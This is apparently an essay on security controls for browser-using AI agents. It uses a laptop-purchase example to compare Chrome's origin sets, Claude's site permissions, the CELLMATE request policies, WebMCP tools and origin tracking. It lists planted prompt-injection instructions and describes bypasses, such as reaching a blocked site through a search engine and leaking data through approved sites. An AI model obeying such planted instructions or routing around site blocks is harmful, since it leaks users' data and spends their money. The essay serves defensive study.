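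It is also unclear who should do the filtering. The mail provider can enforce a limit most reliably, but it offers only the permissions it has chosen to build. A browser can filter any site, but it has to infer what each part of a page is from the page's structure. A language model can filter messages by topic, but an attacker may be able to manipulate it. Defences that label and mask the untrusted parts of a page have a related weakness, since one wrong label can let an attack through.

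If the filter runs on the agent vendor's servers, the vendor has already received everything the filter removes. Running it on the user's own computer avoids this, but a model small enough to run there may be worse at recognising what the task needs.

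## Which sites may the agent read, and on which may it act?

Filtering what the agent sees inside a mailbox takes separate work for every mail site. A coarser limit that works on any website is to have the browser keep a list of sites for the task and stop the agent from using the others. For the laptop task, the list would include the company mailbox, the shop and the expense system, but not the bank or the private mailbox. Chrome and Claude's browser extension both restrict agents by site, and employers can add their own rules.

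### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google announced a design called Agent Origin Sets in December 2025. As Parker describes it, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session:

- From a read-only origin, the model may receive content, but the agent can't click or type there.
- On a read-writable origin, the agent may also click and type.

Data from either set can go only to origins in the read-writable set. Chrome enforces part of this by not sending the model anything from origins outside the sets. If the shop's page contains an advertisement in a frame from an origin outside the sets, the model receives the page without the frame. The same filtering would protect a mail page from a hostile advertisement, because the model would never read the advertiser's instructions.

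The planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, reads web pages and may therefore follow a prompt injection. It can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. The planner may also use pages the user has shared with it, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

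The User Alignment Critic is a model that compares proposed actions with the user's goal. When the planner proposes opening a page on a new origin, a variant of this model checks the origin before Chrome starts loading the page. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself.

A fixed rule also rejects any address the model writes unless it is already known and public, because an address can carry stolen data. If a hostile email tells the agent to open "attacker.example/?budget=900", the rule should reject the address, since nobody has published it. An attacker might get around this by publishing a separate page for each possible budget and having the agent open the right one, although the attacker's site would still have to seem relevant to the task. The rule also makes some legitimate tasks harder. For example, mailbox search results don't have a public address,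 so the agent has to reach them by clicking.

### What Google has shipped

The first version tracked only the read-writable set. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on January 28, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Around that time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found that Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other sites, as would be expected if Chrome was not yet filtering frames by origin.

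The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, shows more of how the browser handles new pages. Each task has its own set of allowed origins. An instruction from Google's servers can add an origin to the set, and so can a confirmation from the model or the user. When the agent's tab is about to load another page, the browser makes these checks:

1. If the new page has the same origin as the current one, the browser allows it.
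2. If a built-in blocklist covers the move, the browser refuses without asking the user.
3. If a built-in allowlist covers it, the browser allows it.
4. Otherwise, the browser carries out a further check before it decides.

Sensitive origins are on a separate list, and being in the task's set isn't enough for the agent to open them. Chromium can also refuse to act on a page for other reasons, such as a lookalike domain, which imitates a well-known site's address. This could stop the agent from buying the laptop at a fake shop.

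Chromium's default settings are weaker than the published design. By default, Chromium checks moves between origins and asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive site, but it does not ask for confirmation of other new origins. The browser might therefore ask the user before the agent visits a bank, but let it open an unfamiliar shop without asking. The code also has an option to hide frames from other sites in screenshots, but it only works with a screenshot method that is off by default.

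We can't tell from these defaults exactly which restrictions apply to a given user, because Google can change such settings remotely for groups of users, and its servers may check a proposed action before the browser receives it. In August 2026, Berschadski described limiting the agent to origins relevant to the immediate task but didn't distinguish those it may only read, so it is unclear whether Google has introduced the read-only set. The existing checks may be one reason Zenity's researchers had trouble getting Gemini to open a hostile address, though they eventually succeeded.

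### The laptop task with both sets

With the complete design, the sets for the example task might look like this:

| Origin | What the task needs | Set |
|---|---|---|
| https://mail.company.example | Find and read the manager's approval | Read-only if the user opens the message; otherwise read-writable |
| https://shop.example | Order the laptop and open the receipt | Read-writable |
| https://expenses.company.example | Enter the claim | Read-writable |
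| The private mailbox | Nothing | Neither |
| The bank | Nothing | Neither |

The mailbox is hard to classify as read-only or read-writable. To find the manager's message, the agent has to type in the search box and click a result, and both count as acting in Chrome's design. Unless the user opens the message first, the mailbox has to be read-writable, which also lets the agent click "Delete" or "Send". "Read-only" here allows much less than a mail provider's read permission, which lets a program search the whole mailbox.

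Even so, the distinction reduces the number of ways data can move. Suppose the agent can read r origins and act on w of them. Each of the w origins can receive data from r − 1 others, so there are w × (r − 1) possible transfers between different origins. With the mailbox read-only, r is 3 and w is 2, which gives four possible transfers, compared with six if the agent could also act on the mailbox. The task needs two, from the mailbox to the shop and from the shop to the expense system.

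The difference grows when the agent does research. If it also reads five review sites, 14 transfers are possible with those sites and the mailbox read-only, and 56 with all eight origins read-writable.

The next table shows how the sets alone, without Chrome's other defences, would handle various planted instructions. It assumes that the user has opened the manager's message and that the mailbox is read-only.

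| Planted instruction | Where the agent reads it | Effect of the origin sets |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the bank balance | Shop review | Block it |
| Find a login code in the private mailbox | Shop review | Block it |
| Open the attacker's site with the laptop budget in the address | Company mail | Block it |
| Forward the manager's message to a stranger | Company mail | Block it, but would allow it if the mailbox were read-writable |
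| Order a different laptop | Shop review | Allow it |
| Change the delivery address | Shop review | Allow it |
| Copy the manager's remarks into a message to a seller | Shop review | Allow it |
| Enter a second, false expense claim | Shop review | Allow it |

The seller's message form is a particular problem because it lets data leave through an approved site. Trail of Bits used the same weakness when it hid stolen data in requests to approved sites.

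The blocks also depend on how accurately the gating function evaluates the planner's proposals. The function doesn't read the hostile page, but the planner does. If a review recommends a price-comparison site run by the attacker, the planner may propose that site, which looks relevant to buying a laptop. An instruction to visit the bank is easier to reject, so attackers have a reason to use task-aligned injections like those Shapira and colleagues described.

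### Permissions the user grants to Claude

Claude in Chrome leaves more of the decision to the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user can respond to a request in three ways:

- "Allow this action" covers one action, and Claude asks again before the next.
- "Always allow actions on this site" lets Claude continue without asking each time, except for certain protected actions, such as downloading a file.
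- "Decline" prevents the action.

The permanent option lasts until the user revokes it in the extension's settings, which also list the approved sites and past permissions. If a user chose it for the company mailbox during the laptop task and later asked Claude to summarise a news site, Claude would start that unrelated task with permission to act in the mailbox. The guide lists no lasting permission to read a site without acting on it.

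The extension's older side panel has something closer to an origin set. In its manual mode, Claude writes a plan from the user's prompt, including the websites it expects to use, and the user can approve the plan or ask for changes. Claude then has to request approval for any other site. Since Claude writes the list at the start, pages it opens later can't have influenced the list. The user also sees the whole list at once, so an unexpected bank or mailbox would stand out.

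Claude doesn't write such a plan in the newer side panel. In manual mode, it asks before each action, and the user can allow that action or all actions on the website. But the default is automatic mode, in which Claude checks its own actions for safety and asks the user only when necessary. Anthropic still lists a prompt before Claude acts on a new site as one of the extension's safety layers, but the documentation doesn't make clear how often users see these prompts in automatic mode.

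Regardless of the user's list, Anthropic blocks adult sites and known piracy sites, and has Claude ask for permission before it accesses financial sites. The company admits it has probably not identified every site in these categories. Claude is also not allowed to make purchases in any mode, so in the laptop task the user would have to place the order.

### Rules that an employer sets

Employers can restrict the agent without relying on each employee's choices. Anthropic lets administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans write an allowlist of sites that Claude may use and a blocklist of sites it may never use. The same lists apply to the Chrome extension and to the browser built into Claude's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads and the employee can use it, but a warning banner appears and Claude's tools are disabled.

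Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists three Chrome Enterprise policies that control auto browse: GeminiActOnWebSettings, GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs and GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs. The names suggest a general setting with lists of allowed and blocked addresses. Administrators can apply Chrome settings to particular groups, so the finance department could have stricter rules than the designers. A change usually takes effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, a long delay if the company has just discovered an attack.

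Google first released auto browse in Chrome 144 to some users outside companies, according to its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*. It has since made the feature available to eligible customers of its Workspace office software in the United States.

| Mechanism | Who decides | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | The gating function, when the planner proposes an origin | The session |
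| Claude's plan in the older side panel | The user, from Claude's proposed list | The planned task |
| "Allow this action" | The user | One action |
| "Always allow actions on this site" | The user | Until the user revokes it |
| Employer's lists for Claude | The administrator | Until the administrator changes them |
| Chrome Enterprise policies | The administrator | Until the administrator changes them |

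An employer's list suits rules that apply to every task, such as keeping agents out of the payroll system. It is too broad for a single task, because an agent that only has to order the laptop can still use every other site on the allowlist. It can also be too narrow. If the employer allows only company systems, the agent can read the approval and enter the expense claim but can't open the shop. Adding the shop for this order would let the agents of everyone the list covers use it too.

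Berschadski also describes a control for companies called data loss prevention, which checks an agent's transfers for sensitive information. This could catch some leaks between two permitted sites, which a list of permitted sites can't stop.

### Why it isn't enough to block the navigation tool

A developer might try to enforce a site list by limiting the agent's navigation tool, which opens an address directly. Meng and colleagues examined this defence using a real attack on OpenAI's Operator. The user asks the agent to investigate an issue in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can post. The attacker's issue contains instructions to open Hacker News, copy the signed-in user's private email address and send it to the attacker's domain.

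When Meng and colleagues blocked direct navigation to Hacker News in preliminary experiments, their test agent went through a search engine instead. They don't give a success rate, but one success is enough to show that an agent can bypass the block. Links, forms, redirects and scripts can all load a new page, so a developer can't list every sequence of actions that leads to the blocked site.

The browser therefore has to check the destination when a page is about to load, whatever caused the load. Chromium pauses the navigation until this check is complete. It also runs safety checks before each of the agent's actions, which helps if a page was already open when the task began. Anthropic's built-in browser similarly disables Claude's tools on a blocked page that the employee opened.

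Chromium's navigation check covers the main page in a tab, but pages also load images and send data in the background. If the agent types the manager's remarks into a form at the shop, a script on that page can send them to another company without opening a new page. To limit such transfers, the browser would have to check individual requests, which is also how Meng and colleagues propose to control actions within a site.

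### When an origin is too large or too small

An origin can contain text from many people. Meng and colleagues assume that an attacker doesn't control amazon.com or github.com but can post a product review on Amazon or an issue on GitHub. A shop's order button may share an origin with a stranger's review. In a company mailbox, a manager's approval may share an origin with a hostile email and a password-reset link. If the agent needs any one of these items, the browser has to allow the origin that also holds the others.

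Two personas can also share an origin. Someone signed in to two Gmail accounts may see one at mail.google.com/mail/u/0 and the other at mail.google.com/mail/u/1. These addresses differ only in their path, which is not part of the origin, so an origin set that allows the work mailbox also allows the private one. The same happens at a shop where the user can switch between company and private accounts. A separate container signed in to only one account would solve this, but the user would need to log in again there.

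Many services instead spread one task over several origins. The shop might show products on one, sign customers in on another and take card payments in a frame from a third. If the set includes only the first, the agent can choose the laptop but can't pay for it.

Chromium has a switch that makes the check for new origins work by site instead, where a site is roughly a registered domain and all its subdomains. This would require fewer checks, but mail.company.example and expenses.company.example would count as one site, and so would Gmail and Google Drive. The switch is off by default, and even when it is on, Chromium still checks each sensitive origin separately.

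Single sign-on makes the boundary harder to draw. An employee may use one identity provider, such as Microsoft or Google, to sign in to dozens of company systems. The agent needs the provider's page to sign in to the expense system, but the same session can also sign it in to payroll. The gate can still block the payroll site, but an agent that can act on the provider's page might approve another program's request for access to the account, and that program could then use that access outside the agent's browser. Anthropic addresses this risk by requiring Claude to always ask before granting an authorisation.

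### How wide should the set be?

If the set of allowed origins is too narrow, the agent can't finish ordinary tasks. If the shop has sold out of the laptop, the agent has to try another shop, which may use a different payment company. It may also need the manufacturer's site to check the memory size. Each of these adds at least one origin, and if the browser asks the user about every one, the user may start approving them without looking.

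Adding all well-known shops in advance would avoid most of these interruptions, but it would also let a planted review send the agent to any of them, including shops where the user is signed in with a saved card. Parker acknowledges that the right balance is hard to find without seeing how the limits affect real tasks, and Google plans to adjust the gating functions. Google also offers researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the agent's security boundaries. Their reports may reveal sets of sites that are too wide, though user complaints are more likely to reveal sets that are too narrow.

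A reasonable compromise would let the agent add read-only origins fairly easily but require stronger evidence before it may act on a new one. The agent could then compare laptops on ten sites but place an order on only one. This would work better for public product pages than for mailboxes, where even reading can expose login codes. The compromise also requires the read-only set that Google left out of its first version.

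Keeping the gating function away from web content also makes it harder to judge unfamiliar sites. Suppose the manager emails an instruction to order from a small supplier that the user has never mentioned. The planner processes the email and proposes the supplier's site, but the gating function receives only the user's request for a laptop from "the shop". If it refuses the site, the agent can't follow the manager's legitimate condition, but if it accepts any plausible supplier, a forged email can add the attacker's shop to the set.

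## How can a rule say which actions are allowed on a site?

A list of permitted sites can't stop the agent from ordering the wrong laptop, because the shop has to be on the list. The user needs a narrower rule, such as "place one order for at most $900 and change nothing else". To enforce it, the browser has to recognise when the agent is placing an order, which is difficult because the agent's commands are only clicks, keystrokes and scrolling.

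### Why rules about clicks fail

Suppose a developer forbids the agent to click the point on the screen where the shop displays its "Place order" button. The rule stops working when the button moves, for instance because the window is smaller or the shop has added a banner. Meng and colleagues point out that the same coordinates can mean different things depending on the site, its current state and the screen resolution. A rule based on the button's label would last a little longer, but shops rename buttons, and pressing Enter in a form can have the same effect as clicking.

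People write rules about orders and deletions, but the program that enforces them deals with clicks. Security researchers call this the semantic gap. Other systems mostly avoid it. An Android app has to call a particular operating system function to get the user's location, so Android can attach a permission to that function. A browser agent, by contrast, uses the same click command for many different actions.

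*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in coding agents, which edit files and run commands. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and checked which ones each agent could bring about in each mode. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the file-editing tool, but the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode because it could also use shell commands. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, and the number fell from 552 to 76. The search-engine detour around a blocked navigation tool is the same failure in a browser, so a rule has to cover every route to an outcome.

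### Rules about requests

When a click changes something on a site, the browser nearly always sends the site an HTTP request, and the request has a much more stable meaning than the click. On GitLab, for example, a POST request to an address ending in "user_settings/ssh_keys" adds a key that can open the user's code repositories. It does so wherever the button was on the screen. CELLMATE, which Meng and colleagues published in December 2025 and have since revised, therefore applies its rules to requests:

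1. The site publishes an agent sitemap, a file that gives a name such as "PlaceOrder" to each request that matters for security.
2. The site or another trusted party, such as an employer, writes policies that allow, deny or set a condition on the named actions.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a separate model call works out which sites the task needs. For each site, the model then picks the smallest set of policies that is enough. It reads only the user's request and the policies, so a hostile page can't influence the choice.
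4. A dialog shows the user the chosen policies and any values in them, such as a spending limit. The user can change these before confirming.
5. A Chrome extension checks every HTTP request from the agent's browser session and blocks those that break the policies. The policies then stay fixed until the user changes them.

The policies for a site must form a partial order so that the smallest set is well defined. If two policies cover the same action, it must be clear which one allows less.

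The extension checks every request, including those a page sends in the background, and blocks these background requests unless the policy lists the server they go to. Sites need such a list because many load their images from other domains. In the researchers' example for Amazon, the list also includes Amazon's advertising servers.

Checking requests also helps against deceptive pages. A hostile page might redirect the browser to the user's mailbox just before the agent clicks, so that the click presses "Delete". CELLMATE checks the resulting request rather than the page's appearance. It would block the visit to the mailbox if the task didn't need that site, and the deletion request if the task only needed to read mail.

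### The laptop order in CELLMATE's notation

The shop's sitemap might include this entry:

```json
{
  "semantic_action": "PlaceOrder",
  "description": "Buy the items in the cart",
  "url": "https://shop.example/checkout/*/place-order*",
  "method": "POST",
  "args": {
    "totalAmount": {
      "type": "number",
      "source": {
        "type": "dom",
        "url": "https://shop.example/checkout/*",
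        "selector": "[sitemap-id='cart-total']"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The address and method identify the request. The "args" part specifies where the extension can find the total. In this shop, as on Amazon, the total appears on the checkout page but not in the order request. The browser discards that page before it sends the order, so the extension has to save the total in advance.

A policy then attaches a condition to the action:

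```json
{
  "name": "purchase_amount_leq",
  "effect": "condition",
  "actions": ["PlaceOrder"],
  "condition": {
    "name": "allowPurchaseIfAmountLeq",
    "parameters": { "maxAmount": { "type": "number" } },
    "args": ["totalAmount"]
  }
}
```

The model selects this policy and takes the value of maxAmount from the user's request. The complete set for the shop might be:

```json
{
  "domain": "shop.example",
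  "selected_policies": {
    "search_products": {},
    "update_shopping_cart": {},
    "purchase_amount_leq": { "maxAmount": 900 },
    "view_receipt": {}
  },
  "allowed_domains": ["images.shop-cdn.example"]
}
```

When the agent submits the order, the extension runs the function allowPurchaseIfAmountLeq, which compares the saved total with 900. A laptop for $879 passes and one for $949 doesn't. An order for exactly $900 also passes, although the user asked for a price under $900. A careful user would change the value to 899.99 in the dialog.

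CELLMATE would reject the example task as worded, because "the shop" doesn't identify a site. Meng and colleagues require the request to name the sites, and grant no access when it doesn't. The user would have to name the company mail, the shop and the expense system. This is a nuisance, but it prevents a forged email from adding the attacker's shop to the allowed sites.

### Two orders of $899

The limit applies to each order separately. A hijacked agent could place an order for $899, then a second one for the same amount, and spend $1,798 without breaking the rule. CELLMATE can therefore count matching requests and include the count in the condition:

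```
allow PlaceOrder if totalAmount ≤ 900 and earlierOrders < 1
```

For the first order, earlierOrders is 0 and the extension allows the request. It then raises the count to 1, which blocks the second order. The extension keeps the count in the browser's local storage. Since it counts requests rather than completed purchases, an order would presumably use up the allowance even if the bank declined the card, and the user would have to raise the limit.

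An out-of-date total can also defeat the limit. Suppose an attacker plants a review telling the agent to change the quantity from one to two and order immediately. If the page still shows $879 when the extension reads it, the extension allows the order, and the shop charges $1,758. Amazon prevents this by disabling its checkout button until the new total appears. For other sites, Meng and colleagues use a small program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes. They describe this as an interim measure, because in general the site has to cooperate. A shop that checks the limit on its own server doesn't have this problem, since the server calculates the price.

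The extension could also read the wrong number. The researchers' entry for Amazon finds the total by its position, in the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line for a discount, the fourth line might no longer be the total. The researchers recommend that sites attach a permanent label to the total, like the "sitemap-id" in the entry above.

### What the policies would stop

Site lists allow several attacks within the shop, the mailbox and the expense system. Policies on named actions stop most of these attacks if each site's sitemap is complete.

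| Planted instruction | Effect of the policies |
|---|---|
| Forward the manager's message to a stranger | Block it, because the task needs only searching and reading |
| Change the delivery address | Block it, if the shop lists this as a separate action |
| Copy the manager's remarks into a message to a seller | Block it, but would allow the same text in a delivery note that is part of the order |
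| Enter a second, false expense claim | Block it, if the policy counts claims |
| Order a different laptop | Allow it, if the price is within the limit |

The mailbox benefits most, because CELLMATE can allow a search even if the mail site sends it by POST. The sitemap identifies the request as a search. The agent can then find the manager's message by itself but can't delete or forward anything.

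The last row is harder to fix because, even if the shop offered a policy that names a product, the user would still have to supply the model name, as with the purchase token.

CELLMATE also doesn't check the content of the actions it permits or track what influenced a request. For example, if it allows an agent to comment on GitLab issues, it doesn't check whether a comment contains private information.

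### How well it worked

Meng and colleagues first tested whether GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can choose the right policies. They took tasks from the WebBench benchmark and rewrote them so that each named its site clearly and included realistic conditions, such as a price limit. They wrote the policies for each site themselves, and two researchers independently labelled the smallest set of policies that each task needed.

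| Type of site | Tasks | Correct policies | Correct policies and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 96.6–99.3% | 81–97% of the 32 tasks with values |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4–100% | 100% of the 5 tasks with values |
| Version control | 24 | 95.8–100% | No policies with values |

Each range runs from the least accurate model to the most accurate. The paper's headline figure of over 94% refers to the third column. For the laptop task, the last column is at least as important, because a spending rule has to include a number. Models often left out a value that the request only implied, such as the initial quantity when the task was to add a hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three.

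Each of these tasks involved one site. In a separate test with tasks that named two or three sites, models identified the sites at least 99% of the time. But the laptop task needs the right policies on three sites. If a model chose correctly 97% of the time on each site and its errors were independent, it would get all three right in about 91% of such tasks.

Meng and colleagues describe three kinds of error in policy selection:

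- **Object confusion.** The user wanted a sofa under $300 on a wishlist, but the model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy had a price limit.
- **Too much access.** The model assumed extra steps that the user hadn't requested, such as additional settings for a new GitHub repository.
- **Too little access.** The user wanted to create a list and rename it, but the model allowed only the creation.

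Granting too much access is worse than granting too little, which only interrupts the task. With too much access, nothing visibly goes wrong, so the user has to notice the extra policy in the dialog.

The second test, which measured enforcement, used attack goals from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents. WASP's own attacks have become rather weak. When the researchers repeated them, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models, so a defence could look good without blocking anything. The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attack goals on GitLab, which directly carried out actions such as deleting a project or adding the attacker as a collaborator. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

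This is good evidence that the extension enforces its policies even when the model has failed completely. All 12 attacks needed an action outside the policies, so the result isn't a success rate for attacks in general. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, most of which misuse an action that the task permits, such as posting a comment. They also didn't measure how often agents complete ordinary tasks with the policies switched on.

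CELLMATE adds little delay. Without it, eleven page navigations on GitLab took an average of 13.93 seconds over 30 trials. They took 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300 entries. The added delay is at most about 0.2 seconds per page, which a user would hardly notice while waiting for the model to decide on each action.

### Requests that the sitemap misses

A sitemap protects only the actions it lists. According to Meng and colleagues, CELLMATE falls back to the status quo if a sitemap is incomplete or wrong. Suppose the shop adds a "Buy now" button that sends orders to a new address, and nobody updates the sitemap. The agent could presumably use this button to buy a laptop that exceeds the $900 limit.

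WebSockets are a second gap, as they are for filters on request methods. Their messages often use a format that only the site's own code can interpret, so a general tool can't easily tell an edit from a deletion. Meng and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

CELLMATE also assumes that the agent can only operate web pages and that no other extension interferes with the browser's requests. A browser maker could make the second assumption unnecessary by building the checks into the browser itself.

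### Who would write the sitemaps?

Every site would have to write a sitemap and keep it up to date. Meng and colleagues think this would take about as much effort as documenting an API, and they note that sites already do similar work. Many send a Content Security Policy, a header that specifies where a page may load scripts from. They also publish robots.txt files for search engines and define OAuth scopes for outside programs.

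The comparison is fair for the initial work but less convincing for maintenance. A robots.txt file can be a few lines long, while a sitemap has to cover every sensitive action. Ordinary visitors will complain when a header that is too strict breaks the page, but a missing sitemap entry causes no problems until an attacker exploits the gap.

The researchers wrote a sitemap for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries for actions on projects. This was relatively easy because GitLab's code is public and its framework, Ruby on Rails, keeps a list that connects each address to a function. They suggest that software could generate sitemaps for popular frameworks in the same way. An outsider mapping an online shop with private code would have to work out what each request does by watching the browser's traffic.

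A site could start with the most sensitive pages. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) cites the security firm HUMAN's finding that 79% of agents' visits in June 2026 landed on product and search pages and only 2.3% on checkout and payment pages. A shop that listed only the requests for placing orders and changing account details would not affect most visits and would still cover the most serious mistakes.

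Meng and colleagues doubt that sites will soon offer agents a separate interface instead, since most sites took about two decades to adopt the encryption behind https. Sites may be slow to write sitemaps too, but an employer or volunteers can write one without the site's help. Large platforms can also add agent interfaces to many shops at once. In August 2026, Shopify added tools for agents to every storefront that uses Liquid, its template language, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*.

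### Typed tools from the site

Shopify's tools use WebMCP, a proposed browser interface through which a page can offer functions to an agent. Each function has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The agent calls the function directly and doesn't have to find the right button. The function then runs in the page, with the user's session. A shop might offer this one for the laptop order:

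```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "place_order",
  description: "Order one product",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      product: { type: "string" },
      maxTotal: { type: "number" }
    },
    required: ["product", "maxTotal"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: true },
  async execute({ product, maxTotal }) {
    return shop.orderIfWithin(product, maxTotal);
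  }
});
```

This narrows the semantic gap because "place_order" has a meaning that a click lacks, so the agent's software can apply a rule to it. But the agent supplies the value of maxTotal. A hijacked agent could enter 5,000, so a program outside the model has to compare the value with the user's limit.

Shopify is more cautious than this example. One of its ten tools, proceed_to_checkout, opens the checkout page with the current cart but doesn't complete the purchase.

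WebMCP is still experimental. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft, not a W3C standard, and it is not on the standards track. In June 2026, the group was preparing to transfer the work to a formal working group (W3C minutes, 2026). Nabors (2026) notes in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the interface has changed several times since March, so early adopters have had to rewrite their code.

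Support is also uneven. On November 5, 2026, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* listed trials in Chrome and Edge that let sites sign up to test the feature with real visitors. Firefox and Safari had not taken a position. ChatGPT's desktop app supports WebMCP, but Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP* reported in October that Claude and Gemini did not support it natively.

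The security review isn't finished either. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the threat model was still a draft on August 20, and W3C's Technical Architecture Group had not delivered its opinion. In one discussion recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation*, the group's members disagreed strongly. One expected people to exploit WebMCP but thought it would go ahead anyway, so the group should try to steer it. Another called it very bad and said that WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, firmly opposed it.

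### Read-only marks are only declarations

A site can mark a WebMCP tool with readOnlyHint if the tool changes nothing, and with consequentialHint if it does something serious or irreversible. Google (2026) describes both as hints that help the agent or browser decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The site's developer sets them, and the tool's function is ordinary page code. Google's description does not require the browser to check that a tool marked as read-only leaves the user's data unchanged.

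Wrongly marking a tool as read-only can therefore be worse than leaving it unmarked. InfoQ (2026) notes that readOnlyHint helps an agent decide when it can safely skip human confirmation. If a shop's developer marks a tool as read-only and a later update makes it reserve the product with a deposit, the agent may use it without asking the user.

A hostile site gains little by falsely marking a tool as read-only, because the tool runs only in the site's own page, where the site's scripts could already do the same things. The larger risk is that the agent will pass private information to the tool. For example, a site could offer a "read-only" warranty check that asks for the full text of the manager's approval email, and the agent would disclose the email by calling the tool.

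Tools can also carry prompt injections. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose name includes an instruction to reveal the user's location. The text a tool returns can also contain instructions. Sites can mark this text with untrustedContentHint, but this again relies on the site to do so. The older Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools on servers, has similar gaps. Its marks for trust and sensitivity were still proposals in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

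The browser enforces some of WebMCP's limits. Other sites can't use a page's tools unless the page lists their origins, and a site can switch the feature off. Google advises developers to be careful even with read-only tools, because a function such as getFavoriteProducts reveals something about the user to every site that can call it.

OpenAI adds its own checks to the site's marks. Its browser shows whether a tool can read data or make changes, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before actions such as purchases and deletions, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*. OpenAI also reviews each tool call for safety but warns that this review doesn't guarantee the site is trustworthy.

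Typed tools don't stop an agent from clicking and typing. ChatGPT, for example, can go back to these if a page has no suitable tool. An agent that stops at Shopify's checkout page could still press the payment button unless its own software prevents this. In a demonstration in Cloudflare's *WebMCP*, a hotel booking tool waits until someone clicks "Confirm Reservation" on the page, but an agent that can click might be able to confirm its own booking.

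| | CELLMATE | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| What the site provides | Names for its existing requests | Functions that the agent can call |
| Who else can provide it | Employers and trusted third parties | Platforms such as Shopify |
| What happens if the agent clicks instead | The same policies apply | The tool's marks have no effect |
| What holds a read-only action to its label | The browser extension blocks other listed requests | Nothing in the browser |
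| Availability | Research prototype | Browser trials and ChatGPT's desktop app |

The two approaches could work together. A WebMCP tool usually has to send a request to change anything on the shop's server, and an extension like CELLMATE could block that request if the user's task allows only reading. The shop would then need both the tools and a sitemap that lists the requests they send.

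## Does separating accounts stop data from leaking between them?

Separate containers keep a user's accounts apart in the browser, but an agent that works in both containers can still mix their data. For example, if the agent reads a manager's email in one container and writes a delivery note for a shop in the other, the browser receives only the finished note, with no record of whether a sentence came from the shop's page or the email.

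Information-flow control tries to prevent leaks by labeling data and tracking where it goes. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it with access control, which only decides whether an agent may access something. Suppose an agent needs a secret key to upload a program to a company's server. Access control has to let the agent read the key, and doesn't limit what the agent does with the key afterwards. Information-flow control labels the key when the agent reads it, passes the label on to anything the agent makes from it, and blocks the key from going anywhere except that server.

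### Why labels tend to spread

A label on a piece of data can record whether an attacker could have written it (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if an attacker could have written either piece, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. For example, a summary of a private email and a public shop review is untrusted, and only people allowed to read the email may see it.

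Ordinary software can apply this rule precisely, because each step shows which values went into the result. A language model uses its whole history to produce each word, so any earlier page may have influenced what it writes. Christodorescu and colleagues call label tracking through a model an open challenge. The safe approach is to give every output the labels of everything the model has read, but this leads to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. After the agent reads one email and one review, everything it writes counts as both secret and suspect, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

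*AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, compares using one label for the whole session with labeling each item. A session-wide label misses nothing, but a single untrusted web excerpt makes most of the agent's memory unusable. Labeling each item is more practical, but an attacker may be able to write text that obscures where an item came from. AgentKernel labels each item despite that risk and relies on separate limits on the agent's tools as a backstop.

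Systems can track items separately in several ways. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), some have a language model inspect the flow of data, while others keep the items in named variables so that ordinary software can follow them. Browser systems of both kinds now exist.

### SOPGuard compares origins before the agent types

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues published with their benchmark in June 2026, asks the model. They built it into the open-source browser BrowserOS, where it works as follows:

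1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database together with the page's origin.
2. When the agent derives something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which stored entries it used. The result inherits the origins of all of them.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's origins. If the text isn't in the database, it asks the model again.
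4. If any of these origins differs from the page's own, the browser pauses and shows the user a pop-up that names both sites. The agent can continue only if the user clicks "Approve".

In the laptop task, the name "ExampleBook 14" inherits the origin of the company mailbox, so the pop-up appears when the agent types the name into the shop's search box and again when the agent enters the receipt in the expense system. Wang and colleagues reason that the user's approval turns an automated transfer into a manual one, which the same-origin policy has always allowed.

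The model was fairly good at identifying its sources. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and correct sets of origins, where 1 is a perfect match. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, it averaged at least 0.955 on tasks with two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did less well, so the method may not suit weak models. Some errors are harmless. For example, if a text came from two sites and the model names only one, SOPGuard still warns when the agent types it into a third.

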